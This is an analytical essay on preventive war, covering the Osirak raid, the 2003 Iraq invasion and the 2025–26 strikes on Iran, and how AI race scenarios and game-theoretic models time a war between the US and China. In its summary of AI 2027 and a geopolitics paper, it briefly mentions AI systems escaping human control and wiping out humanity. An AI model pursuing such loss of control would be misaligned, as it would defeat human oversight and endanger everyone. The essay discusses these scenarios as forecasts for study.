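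This expense is the basis of the best defence of the raid. Jeremy Tamsett argued in 2004 that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, and that Iraq never overcame the technical problems this involved. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower and harder. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for Osirak's output, 25 kg of plutonium a year, was three times even the Israeli estimate, and that Tamsett underrated what Iraq achieved with uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997.

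Much of the disagreement is about how determined Saddam already was to build a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that if he pursued one in earnest, he would have got it with probability 0.5 without an Israeli attack, but only 0.3 by the harder route left after a raid. Suppose also that a raid makes him pursue the bomb in earnest with probability 0.9, whatever he intended before. The chance of an Iraqi bomb after a raid is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Without a raid, it is 0.5 times the chance that he would have pursued the bomb in earnest anyway, so the raid makes an Iraqi bomb less likely only if that chance was above 0.54. If inspectors and fuel controls would have cut the 0.5 to 0.3, as Reiter's argument suggests, that chance would have to be above 0.9.

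The evidence on Saddam's intentions is mixed. Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Another of the scientists, Imad Khadduri, claimed that the weapons programme began only after the attack, which Reiter thinks is probably an overstatement. Saddam may well have wanted a bomb before 1981 but not yet organised anyone to build it, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

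The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes an early, secret US State Department intelligence assessment that the raid was a temporary setback and might have done more harm than good. Iraq's nuclear programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. Israel could not have foreseen any of this in 1981. Fields thinks Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait.

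### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

Osirak is the most famous attack on a nuclear programme, but one disputed case cannot show when states attack such programmes or whether the attacks work. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. The attacks that were only considered matter a great deal, because almost all the actual strikes took place during wars that had other causes. These strikes include Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's attacks on Iran's Bushehr power plant in the 1980s.

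A statistical analysis found that states attack when they feel highly threatened by what the other side might do with a bomb. A history of violent conflict between the two countries is usually necessary. States are also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian government than a democratic one. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

That last result is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but that India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared other countries would condemn it. He also thinks the likely military consequences helped stop the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994. Governments that found an attack too dangerous to consider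 seriously would not appear in the data as deterred. And with so few attacks, a statistical test could easily miss an effect. The finding on threat therefore looks more reliable than the one on deterrence.

The companion study, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined whether sixteen attacks from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's nuclear progress. Peacetime strikes did, though only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because they often missed, or because the attacker did not know where the important plants were. In 1991, for example, American aircraft did not bomb several Iraqi nuclear sites because US officials did not know they existed.

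The attacks that worked came long before a bomb was imminent, when they were also hardest to justify legally. Bas and Coe found that governments tend to consider an attack as a programme nears success. By then, the target may have many plants, some of them hidden. Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have attacked enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, but not those on the verge of having a weapon.

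Only two strikes in the period came in peacetime, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Israel made both, so they are weak evidence for any general rule. In the second, in September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush thought an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". Few governments condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the site and never rebuilt the reactor.

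Iraq and Syria each depended on a single plant and a foreign supplier, yet after Israel's attacks Iraq redoubled its efforts and Syria apparently gave up. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, while one further along has more to lose by stopping. That fits Syria better than Iraq, which was also at an early stage in 1981. Iraq's greater oil wealth and its own scientists may have mattered more than how far its programme had advanced.

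### The war of 2003

After the 1991 war, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Inspectors dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. By then the September 2001 attacks had made the American government much less willing to tolerate uncertain threats, and its new strategy had broadened the idea of imminence to include them.

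In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. If Iraq had to make its own bomb material, the likely date was 2007 to 2009, still several years away. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The CIA believed that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, but Energy Department experts doubted it. That month, President Bush argued against waiting for proof, because the "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud.

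Over the next months the evidence for a nuclear programme weakened. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that the programme had revived. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said that the remaining tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Waiting would have been awkward, since a large army was already in Kuwait and summer was coming. But Iraq had nothing comparable to a reactor about to start, and a few more months would have made the country barely any harder to defeat.

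The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of Iraq's larger, declared stockpile, mostly between 1992 and 1994. The group found only chemical weapons left over from before 1991. It also judged that Saddam had hoped to resume some weapons work once economic sanctions ended, so the fear of a future Iraqi threat had some basis, although the claim that one already existed was wrong.

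Iraq did much to cause the mistake. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed large stocks of weapons, with no inspectors present and few usable records. It did this to hide how much it had once had, but then could not prove what it had destroyed. For years its officials lied about past programmes and blocked inspectors from sensitive sites, partly to protect Saddam's security. Saddam wanted the inspectors to believe that he had no such weapons, but he also wanted Iran to think he might. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had feared revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran more than he feared the American response.

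Even a cooperative government would have found it hard to prove that it had no hidden programme. Suppose an observer puts the chance of such a programme at 0.8, and inspectors would have a 0.3 chance of finding it if it existed. If they search and find nothing, the observer's estimate should fall only to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.2), or about 0.74. If the inspectors had a 0.9 chance of finding it, the estimate should fall to about 0.29.

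American officials had reason to distrust inspections, because in 1991 they had discovered a huge secret programme that the IAEA had missed despite regular visits to Iraq's declared sites. Iraq had built it in secret largely because of Israel's 1981 raid, so the raid probably made Iraq's truthful denials less believable in 2002. Iraq's record also let officials interpret almost anything as deception, even a search that found nothing.

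Historians dispute how much Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction mattered to Bush relative to other aims, such as showing American strength or spreading democracy. Viewed as a preventive war, the 2003 invasion resembles the case in Debs and Monteiro's model in which a much stronger state attacks a rival that is not arming. It also fits poorly with Schweller's claim that democracies do not wage preventive wars, although Iraq could never have overtaken the United States.

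The invasion toppled Saddam within three weeks and removed any chance that he would rebuild his weapons programmes. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the insurgency that followed, before American forces left at the end of 2011.

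## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Osirak was a single unfinished reactor, and by 2003 Iraq had no nuclear programme left to attack. In 2025 Iran had thousands of centrifuges at several sites, one of them inside a mountain, and a stock of uranium that it could have turned into bomb material within weeks. International inspectors still visited the main plants. Israel attacked the programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, now also hoping to bring down the Iranian government. That war had not ended by early December.

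### Twelve days in June, then nine months of war

Iran agreed in 2015 to strict limits on enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope used in nuclear bombs. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreement's limit of 3.67 per cent. In the spring of 2025 Trump opened new talks and gave Iran sixty days to reach a deal. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that day.

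Israeli aircraft hit nuclear sites, air defences and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and more than ten nuclear scientists. Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment halls under the mountain at Fordow. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, the two main enrichment sites, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and stored much of its stock. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

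In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched Operation Epic Fury while talks on the nuclear programme continued. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also struck commercial data centres in March, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

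Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in April, but the talks that followed failed and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. In June the two governments agreed a memorandum to end the war. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and waived American sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The negotiators had sixty days to settle the nuclear question. Fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked ships in the strait, and Trump declared the ceasefire over, as Holland and Alashray reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026).

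On 4 December the strait was still closed to ships without Iran's permission, and the American blockade was still in force. Iran's top security official said his government's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said he no longer needed a deal, and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

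### How close Iran was to a bomb

In June 2025 Iran was very close to having the uranium for a bomb, but further from having a working weapon. About seven of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching the uranium to 60 per cent means removing about 988 of those thousand atoms, and reaching the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer means removing only about four more.

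The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, more than twice as much as the previous October. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's figure of roughly 25 kg each. In May the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb.

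Iran had run an organised nuclear weapons project until 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that her agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised a restart. At the end of May the IAEA reported no credible sign of an ongoing, organised secret programme. *The New York Times* had reported in February, however, that Iranian scientists were exploring a faster route to a crude bomb in case their leaders asked for one.

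Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on 13 June that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within a few months. CNN reported days later that American analysts thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a crude device takes much less time to build than a missile warhead. The more important disagreement was over whether Iran had decided to build either. Israel published little of the evidence for its claim, and Trump simply said that Gabbard was wrong.

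The case for urgency was weaker in February 2026. Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States, although he had said in June 2025 that the strikes "obliterated" the enrichment sites. The DIA did not expect Iran to have such missiles before 2035. The IAEA had no evidence that Iran was making a weapon, but it could no longer check. It had reported the uranium stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram in June 2025, but by February it could not say how much was left or where it was.

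### Preemption, prevention and the law

Israel Katz, the Israeli defence minister, called both attacks preemptive. The first was preventive by the definitions used here, since Israel's main argument was that Iran would soon have a bomb, not that it was about to use one. Israel also worried about Iran's growing stock of ballistic missiles, another danger that would increase over the following years. Israel could reasonably claim that it was not at peace with Iran. The two countries had attacked each other directly twice in 2024, and Iran's allies had been fighting Israel since October 2023.

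In 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that American bases faced an imminent threat because Israel was going to attack Iran, and Iran would then retaliate against them. This counts as preemption only if the United States could not have stopped Israel, because otherwise it could have avoided the Iranian attack by restraining its ally. Trump denied that Israel had drawn him into the war, and said he thought Iran was going to attack first. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence of that.

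The stated aims of Epic Fury were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons. Most of these aims concern what Iran might do later, so the preventive motive probably mattered more than the preemptive one. Trump's hope of overthrowing the government was neither preventive nor preemptive, although a new government might also have removed the fear of an Iranian bomb.

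Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American justification on 21 April 2026 in a memorandum that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He called the operation "only the latest round" of an ongoing armed conflict, and said the United States was defending itself and, at Israel's request, Israel. Lewis and Zengerle list the Iranian actions he cited, including attacks by Iran-allied militias on American forces, the missile strikes on Israel in 2024 and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. If the conflict had never stopped, the United States did not have to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent.

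That argument makes the legality of the 2026 war depend on the June 2025 war and on what came before it. It also treats eight months of ceasefire as a pause in the same conflict. If two hostile states can always treat a new attack as a continuation of their last exchange of fire, Webster's test will rarely restrain either of them. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer quoted by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, called the memorandum an "overly permissive justification" that could further weaken the legal limits on force. His critique, Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), notes that the explanation came almost two months after the war began. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of how the government defended its decision than of the reasons for it.

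Other defenders of the attacks rely on a looser reading of imminence. The American law professor Michael Schmitt has long supported the view that a state may act at its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is not due for some time. This comes close to making the endgame a legal category. But the rule also requires that the enemy has decided to attack. Iran had not built a nuclear bomb, and nobody has produced evidence that it had decided to attack Israel with one.

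The UN secretary-general condemned the 2026 strikes, and Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* reports significant criticism from international lawyers. The Security Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states. Khachatryan warns that China, Russia and India could use the American precedent too.

### Why June 2025, and why February 2026

The attack in June 2025 came when the material for a bomb was almost ready, as Bas and Coe would predict. But by American estimates, Iran had been within a few weeks of having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb since about 2022, and Israel did not attack then, so the growth of Iran's uranium stock may not fully explain the timing.

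Netanyahu said that he ordered preparations in November 2024 and first planned the attack for the end of April 2025. Israel had just killed the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an attack on itself, and had destroyed much of Iran's best air defence in October. Iran lost another ally that December when the Assad government in Syria fell, which also opened a safer route for Israeli aircraft. Netanyahu gave the order before most of the growth in Iran's stock of enriched uranium and before the "recent" weapons work that he cited in June. He argued that losing Hezbollah would make Iran hurry towards a bomb.

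When a rival is temporarily weak, its expected recovery is itself a shift in power. In the yearly bargaining model, an expected fall of about seven percentage points was enough for a state to attack. New air defences and a rebuilt Hezbollah could plausibly have made that much difference to Israel. Iran was also digging a new site under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, which might have been even harder to destroy than Fordow. Waiting would therefore have made an attack harder, whether or not Iran was about to build a bomb.

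Diplomacy and politics probably determined the month in which Israel attacked. It attacked on the sixty-first day after the talks began, just after Trump's deadline passed, although the negotiators had planned another round for 15 June. The IAEA's finding on 12 June gave Israel a useful public argument. Netanyahu's coalition survived an attempt to dissolve parliament that week, but he had set an earlier date for an attack months before, so the vote can explain little about the decision to attack.

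Nuclear progress is an even weaker explanation for the February 2026 attack. The June 2025 strikes had destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors knew well, so Iran was almost certainly further from a steady supply of bomb material than it had been the previous summer. The best nuclear argument for attacking was that nobody outside Iran could see its progress any longer, which is the danger in Debs and Monteiro's model.

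Iran was also weaker than it had been for decades. Its currency had collapsed in December, the protests had shaken the government, and the country had not had time to rebuild its air defences. Netanyahu urged Trump to strike the leadership, and news reports describe the intelligence Netanyahu supplied as decisive. The negotiations had produced no agreement, but they had not broken down, and the two sides had met in Geneva two days before the attack. The evidence suggests that Israel and the United States attacked more because they expected to lose this opportunity than because of a nuclear deadline.

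The question about domestic politics came up again in November 2026, when sources told CBS News that Netanyahu, by then a caretaker prime minister, was considering new strikes. His opponents pointed out that heavy fighting could let him form an emergency government and stay in office longer. His office denied a report that he had nearly ordered an attack. Powell's model shows how such a motive could work, but not whether Netanyahu acted on it.

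### What the bombing did to the programme

Officials gave very different estimates of the damage within two weeks of the June 2025 strikes.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | President Trump | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| 24 June | DIA, in a leaked first assessment | A setback of a few months (low confidence) |
| 25 June | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Key plants destroyed, needing years to rebuild |
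| 29 June | IAEA director general Rafael Grossi | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon | A setback of one to two years, probably nearer two |

Some of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Rebuilding Natanz might take years, but Iran could run a few hundred centrifuges in an ordinary workshop much sooner. The attack's value depends heavily on which estimate is right. Under the assumptions used earlier for a Chinese bomb, a two-year delay averts 19 per cent of the total harm and a six-month delay about 5 per cent.

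Reuters wrote in November 2026 that the June 2025 campaign had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants other than the one at Isfahan. Iran has shown no public sign of large-scale enrichment since then, so the DIA's first estimate of the delay seems too low. But the second war hit several nuclear sites again, so the first campaign alone does not explain the delay. Iran's leaders may also have chosen not to rebuild where satellites could watch them.

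Neither campaign is known to have destroyed the uranium stock. In March 2026, Grossi said that what remained was mainly in tunnels at Isfahan, where his agency thought there was a little over 200 kg, with some more at Natanz. Newsbeast's *The US and Iran consider a temporary deal instead of a permanent peace*, a Greek article relaying Reuters, gives these figures. Two hundred kilograms would be enough for nearly five bombs. In June, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Satellites have since recorded vehicles near the tunnels, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

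Trump considered sending troops to seize Iran's enriched uranium but dropped the idea by June. According to Mint's *US-Iran News LIVE Updates*, the raid would have needed weeks on the ground, and he feared a "Jimmy Carter" moment, a reference to Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. An agreement might have dealt with the uranium more reliably than bombing. According to Iran International's *Iran ready to dilute enriched uranium, rejects transfer abroad* (2026), an Iranian source said in May that Iran would dilute the uranium to 20 per cent or less but would not send it abroad or halt enrichment for twenty years.

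Inspectors lost access to most of Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian news site Tabnak published the IAEA's latest account of how this happened in *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. Iran still allowed visits to undamaged sites for a time. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in June 2026 that inspectors could return to the bombed sites within days, and Iran denied it the next day.

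By November 2026 the inspectors' only recent visit had been to the Bushehr power station, in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in twenty years. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the next board meeting.

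The agency is most worried about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected. It does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works or whether it holds any nuclear material. If the plant survived and has centrifuges, Iran could have both the uranium and the means to finish enriching it. But Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that failure to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. Nobody outside Iran can yet say how long the attacks delayed a bomb, or whether Iran's new leaders are keener to have one than Khamenei was.

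Trump's targeting plans suggest that the programme still concerns him. In late November he said Iran had been unable to do anything with the bombed sites, but that he would hit Pickaxe Mountain if fighting resumed, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

### Retaliation, costs and earlier forecasts

The first war was short, and Iran kept its retaliation against the United States limited. Israeli attacks killed more than a thousand people in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty in Israel. Hezbollah stayed out of the war, and oil kept flowing through the Strait of Hormuz.

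The second war has killed thousands. In Lebanon alone, where Hezbollah joined the fighting in March, the health ministry had counted more than 3,300 deaths by early June. The Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November. CBS News reported in December that oil still cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war. High fuel prices and the war's unpopularity contributed to Trump's party losing control of Congress in November. Israel and the United States badly damaged Iran's navy, air force and missile forces, but Khamenei's son succeeded him and the government survived.

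American officials had predicted the effect on the nuclear programme fairly well. In December 2011 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, said an attack would at best delay an Iranian bomb by one or two years, the same delay the Pentagon estimated after the June 2025 strikes. In 2012 a group of former officials called the Iran Project thought a sustained American campaign could delay a bomb by up to four years and an Israeli campaign by up to two. Both forecasts could still prove wrong, because Iran might finish a bomb quickly from its surviving uranium or might never try.

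The political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Colin Kahl disagreed in 2012 about how Iran would retaliate. Kroenig argued in *Time to Attack Iran* that the United States could keep a war small by making clear that it wanted only to destroy the nuclear sites, not to overthrow the government. Kahl replied in *Not Time to Attack Iran* that the war would be messy and violent and would probably spread.

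Kroenig's forecast fits June 2025, while Kahl's fits 2026. Iran was weak both times, but in 2026 the attackers killed its leader and called on Iranians to overthrow the government, so its rulers had much less reason to hold back. Kroenig had made his forecast conditional on reassuring Iran's rulers. But the limited war he recommended did not resolve the nuclear dispute. The attackers went to war again eight months later, with the uranium still in Iran and no inspectors to account for it.

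## Where AI race scenarios and games place the war

Writers on a race for advanced AI have no comparable war to study, so they use scenarios, which tell one possible story in detail, and games, which reduce the race to a few moves and payoffs. Most feature the United States and China. They tend to place the danger of war late in the race, when one side is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Some of the games cannot produce a war during the race because attacking is not one of the moves.

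### Military options in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, follows the race month by month. A Chinese group called DeepCent trails an American company called OpenBrain. The scenario mentions military force at three points before the autumn of 2027.

| Date in the story | State of the race | What the governments consider or do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and is about six months behind | Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan |
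| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's newest model | American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | China is two months behind, but American research is moving faster | The White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan |

None of these discussions leads to an attack. The story later splits into two endings. The two governments reach a deal in both, but in one, AI systems that nobody controls go on to wipe out humanity.

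America, the leading state, asks for a plan to bomb data centres as a last resort if its lead is threatened. Models of preventive war would predict this from the state that is falling behind. China's hawks focus instead on Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. By then, AI makes research 25 times as fast in America as it would be with people alone, and 10 times as fast in China. At the American rate, a two-month lead is worth about four years of ordinary progress in research methods.

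The clearest choice between acting early and waiting concerns theft. In mid-2026 Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, because the company will then tighten its security. If China waits, it can steal a better model, unless OpenBrain improves its security first. China waits about half a year and succeeds, while Russia waits too long and fails. A government deciding when to bomb a weapons programme has much the same problem, though failure would be far more dangerous.

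Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if everyone could see that the United States would have superintelligence three months before China, the Chinese government might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. At best, he thinks, seeing this in advance could give the two countries a chance to make a deal.

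### The trailing state's last chance

War is one of the main outcomes in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). The paper assumes that no international arrangement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and that AI advances fast enough to automate most AI research and provide great military power. Superpowers then race for systems that would give them an overwhelming advantage. One of them may dominate the rest, people may lose control of the AI, or a trailing superpower may attack because its defeat is imminent.

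In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the attack comes late because of how the lead grows. The paper treats access to AI as the one factor that overwhelmingly decides the outcome. Once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader can only pull further ahead. The trailing state can no longer hope to catch up on its own, much like the declining state in the bargaining model as it approaches the large step.

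But if the leader's advantage is bound to grow once research is automated, a trailing state that believes this already expects to lose, so it has no need to wait until its rival is about to win before attacking. The paper's reasoning therefore implies a danger of war from the moment research is automated, or earlier if the trailing state sees automation coming. The lead may also be less secure than the paper assumes. In AI 2027, China cuts its lag from six months to two, largely by stealing a model.

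Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect an attack before superintelligence is finished. They dispute the argument that the United States must build it before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They reply that a rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it. The rival would have to attack before the project was complete, because if it could still deter the United States afterwards, the American advantage would not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it would be preventive unless the United States was about to attack.

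The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games can show how people reason under the rules, but the rules include the designers' assumptions about AI.

They see three ways the United States might avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, which they think unlikely because such a project would need so much power, equipment and staff. Or China might think its chance of winning the race was good enough that it didn't need to attack. That would require a very close contest, with little time left for safety work.

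If China can steal American research, it can keep up without fighting, so better American security could make an attack more likely. Moving the work into a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman describe one case in which the endgame would come early. If the leader pulled ahead gradually, the losing states would see the result well in advance and could intervene "far before" the advantage became decisive. They think this path is unlikely, because rivals would probably keep up with gradual progress. But the case is consistent with Krainin's result that a long, foreseeable decline can cause war near the start of the decline. A sudden leap in capability would favour a late attack, provided the other side could see it coming.

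Their formal game is simpler than this argument. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but this looks like a slip, because a state facing a racer would then do better not to race.) Each state prefers to hold back if the other will, so the problem is trust. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Holding back is therefore better when q is above 1/9.

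That low threshold depends on the large payoff for mutual restraint. The danger of war is one reason a race is worth so little to both sides, but the game does not model when a war would start, because neither side can choose to attack.

### A RAND game without attacks

The same is true of a game from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at most cognitive work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. One country builds AGI first and gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology will spread.

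If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives. The loss covers accidents, misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

Acceleration raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. With illustrative values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the country benefits from accelerating only if c is less than 12.

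| Own pace | Rival's pace | Own payoff if c = 5 | Own payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 65 | 50 |

When c is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint (70) to mutual acceleration (65). When c is 20, a country accelerates only if it expects its rival to, so restraint can hold if each trusts the other.

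The second version of the game has many rounds and ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect the profits from ordinary progress in AI. If they must stick to the pace they choose at the start, both will keep to the baseline when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is the interim profit when both choose the baseline and F is a country's profit when it accelerates alone. With c = 5, the expression in square brackets is 7. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, restraint needs to be only about 0.8 a round more profitable than accelerating. If the chance is one in two, it needs to be 7 more profitable. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed throughout each game, but the comparison suggests that restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

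Great-power conflict is only part of c, the harm the countries suffer at the end. A country that is falling behind cannot attack to avoid losing.

Suppose the game also let either country end the race by attacking, for a payoff of 45 after its losses in the war. If both countries are accelerating and c is 5, a country with a chance q of being first expects 35 + 60q from continuing the race. At even odds that is 65, so it has no reason to attack. It would attack only if its chance of being first fell below one in six, which would make this the usual kind of late war.

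Suppose that the loser gets nothing, so B is 0. Continuing is then worth only 100q − 5, and a country attacks once its chance of winning falls below one in two. This means it attacks as soon as it falls behind instead of waiting for the endgame. The timing of the war therefore depends heavily on what leaders think will happen to the loser. In the RAND game, the loser still gains something from AGI, but in scenarios where defeat is total, a trailing state has reason to attack much earlier.

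### What changes when states can strike

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game between the United States and China that includes hostile acts from the start. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the first version, which is played only once, both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes competition more tempting and the situation less stable.

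A small example with made-up payoffs shows how strikes could do this.

| Own move | If the rival cooperates | If the rival sabotages | If the rival strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Without the last row and column, both states sabotage and get 3 each. Once they can strike, a state that expects the other to sabotage prefers to strike, because it gets 4 instead of 3. A state that expects a strike also prefers to strike, because it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by waiting. Both therefore strike and get 1 each, less than the 3 they would each get if both sabotaged.

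If war is more destructive, so that striking first is worth only 2, mutual sabotage can last. But each state will still strike if it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike. This is the same reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can start a war at any stage of a race once the means of attack exist.

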